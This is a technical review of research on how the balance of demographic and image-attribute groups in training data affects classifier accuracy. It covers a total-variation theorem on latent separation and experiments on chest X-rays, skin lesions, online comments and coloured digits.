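Since the pooled term can only shrink as n grows, the formula cannot describe cases where extra data does harm. Rolf and colleagues found such a case in ISIC, which combines images from several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Its images were all benign, and many contained coloured dots that made them easy to recognise. Leaving SONIC out of training raised AUROC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

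*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) notes that Rolf and colleagues' approach requires sampling from each group's distribution. In practice, new examples often come from somewhere else. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care records from one American hospital and then added 1,000 from another, repeating this across 12 hospitals. At one hospital, adding records from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Neither the change in an ethnic group's share of the data nor the number of its patients added reliably predicted whether accuracy for that group would rise.

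One remedy is to stop treating all other groups' data as interchangeable. Researchers who train multilingual language models face the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) relates each language's loss to its own share of the training text by a power law. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) instead predicts each language's loss from the shares of all the languages, so Spanish text could count for more than Korean text in a prediction about Portuguese, but this approach has more parameters to estimate.

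### Choosing a mix from a pilot sample

Rolf and colleagues also tried using the formula to plan a new training set. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews from Goodreads, fitted the curves to subsets of it, and calculated which mix would minimise the higher of the two groups' losses. They repeated this with ten pilot samples and compared the recommendations with the best share they found by trying every whole percentage.

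| Size of the new training set | Recommended share of history reviews, lowest to highest | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

On average, the recommended mixes gave the worse-off group a lower loss than either equal shares or the genres' natural proportions, without raising the population loss. The best mix for the worse-off group was almost entirely fantasy, apparently because ratings of fantasy books were harder to predict.

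But an engineer has only one pilot sample. For a training set eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share of history reviews was almost zero based on one sample and 82% based on another. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the recommendation as one signal among many, especially when the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because every point on the curve requires training a model. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, compared a simplified version of it with a formula based on how easily a model can distinguish the relevant features. They used synthetic pictures of four groups: land and water birds, each on land or water backgrounds. The simplified version added examples to one group at a time, retrained the model and measured what had helped, which took five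 training runs for each estimate. After 15 adjustments to the mix, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% with the simplified version and 84.2% with the formula, which needed no additional training runs to choose each adjustment. This result is only weak evidence about the full curve, since Pan and colleagues never fitted it.

### Groups with no trend

The formula is hardest to fit in exactly the cases that most need explaining. Alloula and colleagues followed Rolf and colleagues' procedure on MIMIC, the chest X-ray collection behind their flat result for older patients. They varied both the mix and the size of the fine-tuning set, then estimated the parameters for men and women, and for side and front views:

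| Group | σ | p | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 1.30 ± 0.00 | 3,137 ± 13,746 |
| Men | 278 ± 647 | 2.00 ± 0.65 | 3,002 ± 13,853 |
| Side views | 4.8 ± 6.5 | 0.85 ± 0.39 | 1.5 ± 4.7 |
| Front views | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.26 ± 0.34 | 2.2 ± 8.9 |

Both fits describe a nearly flat line, even though their coefficients, taken literally, imply that women's own images are useless and men's are enormously valuable. For men, p = 2, so even a σ of 278 adds less than 0.001 to the loss once the training set contains 10,000 images of men. For women, the exponent of 1.30 has no meaning because it applies to a term that is zero.

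If loss does not change with n_g, the data cannot determine σ or the exponent. σ could be zero with any exponent, σ could be large with an exponent that makes the term vanish, or the exponent could be so close to zero that the term acts as part of the floor. Small amounts of noise determine which of these the fit produces. Alloula and colleagues suggest that Rolf and colleagues avoided the most severe form of this problem because all their groups improved at least somewhat with a larger share. Rolf and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this explanation. For fantasy reviews, which have one of the flattest own-group curves, the fitted σ was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69.

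Alloula and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to each group's performance as its share goes from 0% to 100% and use its slope to measure allocation sensitivity. A line can have a slope of zero, so it can also describe groups whose performance does not depend on their share. However, it averages over thresholds, such as the minimum share of each sex that Larrazabal and colleagues' results suggest. When Alloula and colleagues measured slopes only between 0% and 10% and between 90% and 100%, the slopes were on average about twice as steep as those over the whole range. The attributes with the steepest slopes were largely the same, so a line is adequate for ranking attributes but not for choosing a share.

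Even a perfectly fitted curve would not explain why X-ray view matters more than sex for this model, or predict whether sex will matter for the next one. A σ near zero restates the finding that a group's own examples add no special benefit, and it comes from the same training runs as that finding. Alloula and colleagues propose predicting σ from latent separation, which they can measure in the pre-trained model before fine-tuning.

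## The mathematical argument that overlapping representations limit the effect of balance

Alloula and colleagues proposed the latent separation hypothesis to explain why some groups' curves are flat. Under this hypothesis, a group's allocation sensitivity depends on how far its latent representations are from those of other groups in the pre-trained model. In last-layer fine-tuning, the final classifier's only information about a patient is the latent representation. If X-rays of sick men and sick women produce the same range of representations, and those of healthy men and healthy women do too, then the classifier learns the same thing from an image of a man as from an image of a woman. But if side views and front views are in different parts of the latent space, a classifier trained only on front views has to extrapolate to classify side views.

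Alloula and colleagues prove, under some conditions, that little separation means little sensitivity. Their evidence that more separation means more sensitivity is experimental.

### The origin in domain adaptation

The idea grew out of a theory of domain adaptation, which concerns training a classifier in one setting (the source) and using it in another (the target). For example, a company might train a spam filter on its existing users' email and then give it to a new user. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) prove that, for any classifier,

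target error ≤ source error + 2 · TV(source, target) + difference in labelling

The last term is zero if the same rule defines spam in both settings. Then, if the TV is 0.05, the filter's error rate is at most ten percentage points higher for the new user than for existing users. Leaving a group out of training creates the same situation, with the other groups as the source and the missing group as the target.

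Ben-David and colleagues objected to using TV here because nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample without making assumptions about the distributions. They also found it too strict, since it counts every difference between the two settings, including those that no classifier of the chosen type could detect. They replaced it with a distance that can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier does no better than chance, the distance is zero.

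A small distance is not enough for good performance. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006) trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of the text:

| Representation | Distance between the two kinds of text (0 to 2) | Error on biomedical text |
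|---|---|---|
| Original features, about 3 million | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Learned projection to 200 numbers | 0.21 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two kinds of text overlap but discarded much of the information the task required. The learned projection used words common to both kinds of text as reference points and produced the overlap without losing that information.

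The 2009 paper also covers training on a mixture of source and target data. According to the theory, all examples should get equal weight if the two settings are identical, and target examples should get more if they differ. With 1,600 features and a distance of 0.715 between source and target, about 3,130 target examples would be enough to make any amount of source data useless. This result is close to the latent separation hypothesis. However, the figures come from minimising an upper bound on the error, and the weighting that minimises the bound may not minimise the error itself.

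### The theorem

Alloula and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same group. Suppose that an engineer keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains two final classifiers on its representations, one with few examples of group A and one with many. Acc′ and Acc″ are the classifiers' balanced accuracies on the whole test set, and Acc′_A and Acc″_A are their balanced accuracies on group A. If the TV between the two groups' representations is at most ε among the positive test examples, and also at most ε among the negative ones, then

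|Acc′_A − Acc″_A| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|

The same holds for the other group. If an attribute has more than two values, ε has to be large enough for the two groups that differ most. The first version of the paper had 4ε, which the revised proof reduces to 2ε.

The total variation distance (TV) between two groups' representations measures how accurately the group can be guessed from a single representation. If the representation is equally likely to come from either group, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, as Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*. That is 50% when TV is 0 and 52% when TV is 0.04.

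The theorem compares the groups separately for each label because a disease is often more common in one group. In the MIMIC X-rays, 28% of images of patients over 60 showed fluid around the lungs, against 16% for younger patients. The two age groups' representations would therefore differ overall even if the disease looked identical in both.

### Why it holds

Take the sick patients in the test set, and suppose that a fraction π of them belong to group A. Write μ_A and μ_B for the distributions of the two groups' representations. The distribution for all sick patients is a mixture, μ = π · μ_A + (1 − π) · μ_B, and subtracting it from μ_A gives

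μ_A − μ = (1 − π)(μ_A − μ_B)

So for any region of the latent space, the probability that a sick patient from group A falls inside it differs from the probability for sick patients in general by at most (1 − π)ε, which is no more than ε.

A classifier divides the latent space into a region it labels sick and a region it labels healthy. Its accuracy on sick patients from group A is the probability that their representations fall in the sick region, so this accuracy is within ε of its accuracy on all sick patients. The same argument works for healthy patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, so the classifier's balanced accuracy on group A is within ε of its balanced accuracy on all patients.

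The rest of the proof uses the triangle inequality. Acc′_A is within ε of Acc′, and Acc″_A is within ε of Acc″, so Acc′_A and Acc″_A differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy, |Acc′ − Acc″|.

Keeping the factor (1 − π) gives a slightly sharper result: 2ε becomes ε if group A makes up half of the test examples with each label, and 1.8ε if it makes up a tenth.

By the same reasoning, a single classifier's balanced accuracies on two groups can differ by at most ε. Klingenberg and colleagues' Alzheimer's networks were 8.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, so the TV between the sexes must have averaged at least 0.085, sampling error aside.

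### An example with bell curves

Suppose that the latent representation is a single number. In group B, it follows a bell curve with mean 0 among healthy patients and mean 2 among sick patients, both with a standard deviation of 1. Group A has the same two curves, shifted up by Δ. For each label, the TV between the groups follows from a formula in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* by Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018):

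TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares the theorem's limit with what would happen to group A if each classifier learned the best cut-off for its training group, which is halfway between the healthy and sick curves. On a test set with equal numbers from both groups, the two classifiers have the same overall accuracy, so the limit is 2ε.

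| Shift, Δ | TV | Largest change the theorem allows | A's accuracy after training on A | A's accuracy after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 8 points | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 77 points | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | No limit | 84.1% | 57.9% |

With a shift of 1, the cut-off from group B falls at the mean of group A's healthy patients, so the classifier labels half of them as sick. The loss of about ten points is still far below the limit of 77, because the theorem covers every possible pair of classifiers, including ones that nobody would train. Once ε reaches 0.5, the theorem no longer limits the change.

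### The overall-accuracy term

The proof does not depend on how the engineer trained the classifiers. It applies equally to a good classifier with a balanced accuracy of 80% and a useless one that labels everyone healthy and scores 50%. Even with ε = 0, accuracy differs by 30 points between these two classifiers, both for group A and for everyone else. The theorem therefore guarantees that overlapping groups gain or lose accuracy together, so a group's accuracy stays the same only if overall accuracy does too.

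When the two groups' representations overlap, there is good reason to expect balance to have a limited effect. A total variation (TV) distance of ε means that examples from the two groups can be paired so that only a fraction ε of the pairs differ, a standard property that Devroye and colleagues use in their proofs. Suppose ε is 0.04 and a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples. Replacing every example from group B with one from group A, while keeping the label mix the same, is then equivalent to changing about 400 representations. A final classifier with a thousand weights will usually change little, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

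A change in the label mix could shift accuracy in both groups at once. In MIMIC, 35% of X-rays from portable machines showed fluid around the lungs, and 11% of those from fixed machines did, so a classifier trained only on fixed-machine X-rays might predict fluid less often in both groups. Alloula and colleagues did not hold the label mix constant in all their experiments, but overall balanced accuracy still barely varied with allocation. Its standard deviation was 0.002 in MIMIC, 0.001 in both the skin-lesion and the online-comment data, and 0.016 in a set of handwritten digits.

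### Differences that the classifier ignores

High separation does not imply high sensitivity. If we remove the shift in the first number from the bell-curve example and add a second number, unrelated to the disease, with a mean of 0 in group B and 10 in group A, the TV between the groups is almost exactly 1. Yet with enough training data from either group, a classifier learns not to use the second number and is equally accurate on group A whichever group the data came from.

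With little training data, a classifier trained on group B could still, by chance, give the second number 5% of the first number's weight. The difference of 10 would then raise every score in group A by 0.5, and group A's balanced accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%. Group B's accuracy would barely change, because its second number stays close to 0.

In real models, the groups' representations can be almost completely separate. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) introduced RAD-DINO, a network pre-trained on chest X-rays. A linear classifier using its frozen representations identified patients' sex with 99.6% accuracy on MIMIC X-rays with no findings. If the sexes are equally common, the guessing formula implies that the TV between the representations of healthy men and healthy women is about 0.99. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports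 an AUROC of 1.00 for predicting sex from RAD-DINO's representations in two other X-ray collections.

At a TV of 0.99, the theorem allows any change in accuracy, so it cannot explain why balancing the sexes had little effect when Alloula and colleagues trained a final classifier on a related version of RAD-DINO. Replacing TV with Ben-David and colleagues' more lenient distance would not help, because a linear classifier can tell the sexes apart very well. The more likely explanation is that the disease classifier makes little use of the features that reveal sex.

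Other work supports distinguishing the information a model contains from the information it uses. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained only to detect disease carry significant information about age, race and sex just before their final classifier. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) caution that it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) found that how strongly medical image models encode a demographic attribute did not predict how much they relied on it. Reliance on an attribute differs from allocation sensitivity, but a classifier that ignores an attribute is less likely to need examples from both groups.

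### When fine-tuning changes the representation

Two models no longer share the same representations after full fine-tuning or low-rank adapter training on different mixes. A version of the theorem still holds if the groups overlap in each model's own representation, because each model's accuracy on a group is then close to that model's overall accuracy. But an engineer can check for this overlap only after fine-tuning both models, and by then it would be simpler to compare their accuracies directly.

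Applying the theorem instead to something both models share, such as the original image, rarely helps. No calculation on an image can increase the TV between two groups, so the pixels separate the groups at least as much as any later layer does. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that the TV between raw inputs is often too large for the theorem to be useful. Pre-training could therefore reduce allocation sensitivity, since a network that discards irrelevant differences between groups brings their representations closer together.

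In experiments with full fine-tuning, separation stayed close to its level in the pre-trained model, whatever the mix of groups. The pre-trained model's separation may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the fine-tuned models' separation. However, the mix of groups had larger effects than in last-layer fine-tuning, so separation alone does not determine how large the effects are.

### Measuring one dimension at a time

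The theorem uses the joint TV, which compares whole representations. Estimating it directly is impractical because even with only two bins for each of 1,024 numbers, a histogram would have 2^1,024 cells, nearly all of them empty. Alloula and colleagues instead sort the two groups' values for each number in the representation into 50 bins, calculate the TV between the two histograms, and average these TVs across all the numbers.

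The average can be far below the joint TV. Suppose a representation has 1,024 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of each is 0.1 higher in group A. The TV for each number is 0.04, so the average is too. But the small shifts add up to a distance of √1,024 × 0.1 = 3.2 between the centres of the two groups, and Devroye and colleagues' formula gives a joint TV of 2Φ(1.6) − 1 = 0.89. Putting the average into the theorem would limit the change in accuracy to eight percentage points, whereas the joint TV gives no limit.

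No formula can recover the joint TV from the single-number TVs, even if the numbers are independent. Kontorovich (2024) shows this in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* with examples in which each number is 0 or 1. Suppose there are 1,024 such numbers. In the first case, each number is always 0 in group B and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being 1 in group A. In the second, each number's probability of being 1 is slightly above half in group A and slightly below half in group B, and the two probabilities differ by 1 in 1,024. Every single-number TV is about 0.001 in both cases, but the joint TV is 0.63 in the first and at most 0.03 in the second.

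The numbers in a real representation are not independent, which can make the average TV either more or less misleading. If all 1,024 numbers in the bell-curve example were copies of one another, the joint TV would be 0.04, the same as the average. But two groups can also differ only in how their numbers are correlated, and then the average TV is zero even though the joint TV is not.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 among patients with the same label. The first is higher by 1 on average in sick patients, and the second has the same average in sick and healthy patients. Within each label, their correlation is 0.9 in group A and −0.9 in group B. Each number on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so the averaged TV is zero. Yet the best classifier for group A subtracts most of the second number from the first, to cancel variation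 unrelated to the disease, while the best classifier for group B adds it. Group A's balanced accuracy would be 87% with its own classifier and 61% with group B's. A group's share of the data can therefore matter even when the averaged TV is low.

Small samples have the opposite effect and raise the averaged TV, because the histograms of two groups drawn from the same distribution differ by chance. Alloula and colleagues' skin-lesion test set had 1,000 images, 175 of them malignant, and even groups chosen at random had a TV above 0.25. This is about what chance would produce, since two random halves would have an expected TV of about 0.4 among the malignant images and 0.2 among the benign ones if the values were spread evenly over the 50 bins.

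Alloula and colleagues put their averaged TVs into the theorem and obtained limits mostly between 0 and 0.25, except on the skin-lesion data. The joint TVs could be much higher, so these limits are not guaranteed.

The averaged TV could still be a useful predictor, perhaps even better than the joint TV. A linear classifier combines all the numbers into one weighted sum, so a difference between groups affects it only if it changes that sum. In the example with 1,024 shifted numbers, randomly chosen weights would typically produce sums whose group averages differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations. The joint TV of 0.89 reflects the weights that separate the groups best, while the averaged TV of 0.04 is closer to the separation that typical weights produce. However, a disease classifier's weights are not random, so only experiments can show whether the averaged TV predicts allocation sensitivity.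 Alloula and colleagues report a significant correlation between the two in all three of their real-world datasets.

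## Measurements of latent separation and sensitivity to balance

To test whether latent separation predicts allocation sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues ran the same experiment on four datasets. They first trained a network on a random sample of the data and measured how far apart its representations of the two groups were. They then fine-tuned it on 11 training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this nine times, once for each combination of three pre-trained networks and three random draws of the fine-tuning data. They tested 25 attributes, including a random split of each dataset as a control, so last-layer fine-tuning alone required about 2,500 models.

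| Dataset | Task | Network | First-stage examples | Fine-tuning examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Is a handwritten digit even or odd? | Small convolutional network | 5,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Does an X-ray show fluid around the lungs? | DenseNet-121 | 33,237 | 22,353 | 26,590 |
| HAM10000 | Is a skin lesion malignant? | ViT-B/16, an image transformer | 2,000 | 3,184 | 1,000 |
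| Civil Comments | Is an online comment toxic? | BERT, a text transformer | 17,920 | 24,000 | 12,243 |

### Coloured digits

The MNIST experiment is the simplest example. Alloula and colleagues coloured the digits red or green and split them in two ways, by colour and by whether the digit was in the lower or upper half of the range. Whether a digit is even can be determined from its shape but not its colour. A classifier fine-tuned only on low digits sees no 7s during fine-tuning, so it isn't trained to classify them as odd.

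Accuracy on red and green digits hardly depended on each colour's share of the fine-tuning set, but accuracy on low and high digits dropped sharply as each range's share fell. The averaged total variation distance (TV) between the two digit ranges was 0.17, about twice the distance between the two colours. The distance between the colours was close to the distance between random halves of the data.

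The groups were equally common in the first stage, had equal proportions of even digits and started with equal accuracy, whether the researchers split the data by digit range or by colour. Nobody could have used those properties to predict that digit range would matter and colour would not. But the experiment compares only two attributes in a deliberately easy case, and anyone who knew the task could have guessed the result without measuring anything. Alloula and colleagues describe the model as generalising to new colours, although the random first-stage sample would have contained both colours.

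### Slopes in medical images and comments

The answer is harder to guess in the other three datasets. The table gives the slope of balanced accuracy as a group's share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups. A slope of 0.034 means that a group's balanced accuracy rises by 3.4 percentage points, on average, when its own examples replace all of the other group's.

| Dataset | Attribute | Full fine-tuning | Last-layer fine-tuning |
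|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | View (side or front) | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| | Scanner (portable or fixed) | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| | Age (under or over 60) | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| | Sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| | Race (white or non-white) | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| | Random split | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| HAM10000 | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| | Location on the body | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| | Sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| | Age (under or over 50) | 0.049 | −0.011 |
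| | Random split | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| | Mentions race | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| | Mentions gender | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| | Year (before or after 2017) | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| | Random split | 0.008 | −0.001 |

Under full fine-tuning, the differences between attributes are large enough to matter. A hospital with a model like the MIMIC one would gain little from balancing race or sex, but several points from ensuring that both X-ray views were present. Under last-layer fine-tuning, the setting the theorem covers, most effects are tiny. In MIMIC, only scanner type has a slope larger than 0.002, and the largest slope in any of the three datasets is 0.020.

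The effects are small partly because the models had already seen every group in the first stage. About 18,600 of the X-rays in MIMIC's first stage came from patients over 60. HAM10000's first stage was much smaller and used fewer images than its fine-tuning stage, which may be why its slopes under full fine-tuning are several times those in MIMIC. When Alloula and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained from scratch on each mix, the slopes of the loss were about ten times as steep as in last-layer fine-tuning. Smaller fine-tuning sets also gave slightly steeper slopes in MIMIC.

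The random splits show how much of these slopes could be noise. Performance on a random half of the skin images should not depend on which half the training data comes from, yet the slope under full fine-tuning was −0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the nine runs. The runs share three pre-trained networks and a test set with only 175 malignant lesions, so the variation between them probably understates the uncertainty. In Civil Comments, the slope for year (0.013) is barely distinguishable from the random split's (0.008).

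For age in HAM10000, the loss improved as a group's share increased, and AUC improved slightly, so the slope of −0.011 may not mean that a group's own data does harm. A likely explanation for the slope is that 27% of the older patients' lesions were malignant, compared with 8% of the younger patients'. A classifier fine-tuned only on younger patients learns that malignancy is rare. Its probabilities then fit younger patients better, which lowers the loss, but it may classify so few lesions as malignant that it misses more of their cancers, which lowers balanced accuracy.

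Averaging over the two groups can also hide opposite effects. If one group gained four points from its own data and the other lost four, the slope would be zero.

### Rarity, initial accuracy and class imbalance

Before examining separation, Alloula and colleagues checked whether three other properties of a group could predict its sensitivity: how rare it was in the first stage, how accurate the pre-trained model already was on it, and how imbalanced its positive and negative examples were. There is an obvious reason to expect each to matter. The model has the most left to learn from a rare group, a group with low accuracy has the most room to improve, and a group with an unusual label mix changes what the classifier learns about how common the condition is.

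All three had exceptions. X-rays showing support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, were a small minority of the data in the MIMIC first stage, but the model's loss on them did not fall as their share of the fine-tuning set rose. Some of the groups on which the pre-trained model did worst also hardly improved.

Other work on the same X-rays shows that rarity is a poor guide to accuracy as well. White patients are the largest racial group in MIMIC, but none of the baseline models in *FairLLaVA* did best on them. The models almost always did best on Black patients, who had less than half as many examples. In PadChest, another X-ray collection, patients over 65 were the largest age group, and no baseline did best on them.

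But the three properties had some explanatory value. Three of the nine correlations tested across the three real datasets were statistically significant, including two very strong ones in Civil Comments. If none of the properties were related to sensitivity, nine tests at the 5% level would usually produce at most one significant result. So Alloula and colleagues' conclusion that these explanations are unreliable seems right, if "unreliable" means that they work in some datasets and fail in others.

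The six attributes in Civil Comments are far too few to separate the effect of a group being rare from the effect of its comments often being toxic. The two rarest groups are comments that mention sexual orientation (3% of the data) and comments that mention race (9%). They are also the most often toxic, at 26% each, compared with 10% or 11% of the comments that don't mention the attribute, and they have the steepest slopes under full fine-tuning.

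### Measuring separation in practice

A latent representation can contain more numbers than a group has test examples, which makes any comparison noisy. Alloula and colleagues therefore applied principal component analysis, which replaces the numbers with weighted sums of them, called components, ordered by how much each varies between examples. They kept enough components to cover at least 70% of the variation, which took between 2 and 81 depending on the dataset and model. They then measured the distance between the two groups on each component, separately for positive and negative examples, and averaged the results.

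The classifier does not necessarily use the components that vary most, and a difference between groups could be in the 30% that the analysis may discard. Alloula and colleagues found similar distances when they used the full representation or kept more components, so discarding components seems to have made little difference in their data.

Besides TV, they used two other distances. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Like TV, they calculated it one component at a time. The Fréchet distance treats each group as a multidimensional bell curve and compares the centres and the covariances, which describe how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together:

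FD = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + Tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_A^½ Σ_B Σ_A^½)^½)

Here μ is a group's average representation, Σ is its covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The three distances respond differently to the same change. Suppose that the representation is a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in group B:

| How group A differs | TV | Wasserstein | Fréchet |
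|---|---|---|---|
| Mean higher by 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean higher by 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |
| Same mean, twice the standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1 |

TV stops growing once the groups no longer overlap, while the Wasserstein and Fréchet distances keep growing. Those two also depend on the scale of the representation. Doubling every number in it would double the Wasserstein distance and quadruple the Fréchet distance without changing how much the groups overlap, so neither is suitable for comparing different models. *Cross-Fusion Distance* (2026) argues more generally that existing distances mix changes that affect the overlap between groups with changes that do not. It proposes a measure meant to respond only to changes that affect overlap. On real datasets whose distribution shifted, this measure tracked the loss of performance more closely than common alternatives.

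The Fréchet distance has an advantage too, since it can detect groups that differ only in how their numbers are correlated. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.9 and −0.9, each group needed its own classifier, but the averaged TV was zero. The Fréchet distance would be about 2.3.

### The correlations

Groups defined by attributes of the image were generally more separated than groups defined by attributes of the person. X-ray view in MIMIC and image source in HAM10000 were among the most separated attributes and also among those with the steepest slopes. Under last-layer fine-tuning, Alloula and colleagues found a significant correlation between separation and the slope of the loss in all three real datasets. The correlations held for all three distances, but the distances are strongly correlated with one another, so they do not provide three separate tests.

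Under full fine-tuning and training from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Each is based on few attributes (eleven in MIMIC, five in HAM10000 and six in Civil Comments, including random splits). To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach 0.60 with eleven independent points, 0.81 with six and 0.88 with five. The lowest correlations are therefore compatible with no relationship. Even a correlation of 0.93 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to almost 1 if it came from five attributes. Alloula and colleagues plot each attribute's two groups as separate points, which doubles the number of points but adds little information about separation, because both groups share the same separation value.

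Training from scratch involves no pre-trained model to measure, so Alloula and colleagues measured separation in a model trained on the natural mix of groups and compared it with the slopes of other models trained on other mixes. This comparison suggests that the relationship also holds outside fine-tuning. The measurement would not help an engineer decide what data to collect before training the first model.

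One attribute, lesion location in HAM10000, goes clearly against the hypothesis. Lesions on the trunk and limbs were about as separated as two random halves of the data, so location should not have mattered. Yet its slope under full fine-tuning was 0.082, and both this slope and its AUC slope were the second steepest of any HAM10000 attribute. The test set may have been too small to reveal a real separation. Or full fine-tuning may have created a dependence on location that the pre-trained representation did not show, in which case measuring the pre-trained model would have led to the wrong conclusion that location did not matter.

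### Separation that arises by chance

Chance differences between histograms inflate the estimated TV, and not only in the small skin-lesion test set. With 50 bins, values spread evenly over them, and m_A and m_B examples of the same label from the two groups, chance alone produces an expected TV of about

√(50 · (1/m_A + 1/m_B) / 2π)

For MNIST, with about 1,000 test images of each label in each group, this comes to 0.13. Real values are less evenly spread, which lowers the figure. The TV of roughly 0.08 between red and green digits could therefore be due entirely to chance.

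The formula also implies that comparisons between attributes are biased, because the TV expected by chance depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Rare groups therefore look more separated than common ones even if they are not. If the Civil Comments test set has the same proportions as the whole dataset, about 370 of its 12,243 comments mention sexual orientation, and fewer than 100 of those are toxic. Averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments, chance alone would then give a TV of about 0.24 for sexual orientation, compared with 0.15 for race and 0.10 for two random halves.

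The slopes under full fine-tuning follow the same order. Part of the correlation in Civil Comments could therefore arise because rare groups are more sensitive and have noisier histograms. The random split does not rule this out, because it divides the data in half and so has a lower TV expected by chance than any rare group. A better control would subtract the TV of a random group of the same size from the real group's TV.

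More elaborate histograms may not help. *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (2017) studies the L1 distance, which is twice the TV, in the easier case where one distribution is known. It proves that if a method first estimates the unknown distribution and then compares it with the known one, its worst-case expected squared error is at least proportional to the number of bins divided by the number of examples. With the same bins, halving the typical error would require four times as many examples. Fewer bins would reduce the noise but could hide real differences.

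### Groups with different label rates

Alloula and colleagues varied 25 attributes, and the overall mix of labels stayed constant or nearly constant for only 10 of them. For the other 15, changing a group's share of the training data also changed how common the disease or the toxic comments were in that data.

This can produce a slope even when the groups' representations overlap perfectly. Suppose the bell curves from the previous section, with a mean of 0 for non-toxic comments and 2 for toxic ones, are identical in both groups, but 26% of group A's comments are toxic and 10% of group B's are. A classifier trained on one group learns that group's toxicity rate, so it overestimates or underestimates toxicity in the other.

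On average, each group's loss would be about 0.05 lower after training on its own data, although the TV between the groups is zero. AUC would not change, because the classifier ranks the comments in the same order whichever group's data it is trained on. Balanced accuracy would rise from 72% to 81% in both groups when the training data switched from B to A. Training on its own data would therefore raise A's balanced accuracy by 9 percentage points and lower B's by the same amount, so the averaged slope would be zero.

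The last-layer results in Civil Comments are similar. The loss fell by 0.026 for mentions of sexual orientation and by 0.022 for mentions of race, by far the largest effects in that dataset. But the AUC slopes were only 0.002 and 0.000, so the groups' own data hardly improved the model's ability to tell toxic comments from others. The pattern was similar for X-ray view in MIMIC, where the loss slope was −0.007 and the AUC slope was zero.

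Calculated from the label rates and last-layer loss slopes that Alloula and colleagues list, the correlation between an attribute's gap in label rates and the size of its slope is 0.81 in MIMIC, 0.79 in HAM10000 and 0.97 in Civil Comments. The gap in label rates is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the main correlation, between separation and last-layer loss slopes. This is compatible with their finding that class imbalance is an unreliable predictor, because they seem to have used how unequal the labels were within each subgroup rather than the gap between the two groups. Separation and differences in label rates could easily occur together. For example, portable X-rays look different from other X-rays, and they also show more disease because hospitals tend to use portable scanners on patients who are too ill to move.

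Label rates explain less under full fine-tuning, where the same correlations are 0.65, 0.39 and 0.91. The AUC slopes are also far from zero, at 0.077 for image source in HAM10000 and 0.089 for sexual orientation in Civil Comments, which a simple shift in predicted probabilities cannot cause. Label rates also cannot explain the slope for lesion location, since 16% of lesions were malignant in one group and 17% in the other. For X-ray view in MIMIC, the AUC slope of 0.012 under full fine-tuning is small but real, and separation is a reasonable explanation.

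Researchers can deal with part of this problem in the test set. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) examines how comparing accuracy between groups can mislead when the groups' data differ. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), which also uses MIMIC, the researchers resampled the test set to represent demographic groups equally while controlling for how common each disease was. But a slope is measured within one group, on the same test examples throughout, so the difficulty lies in the training data.

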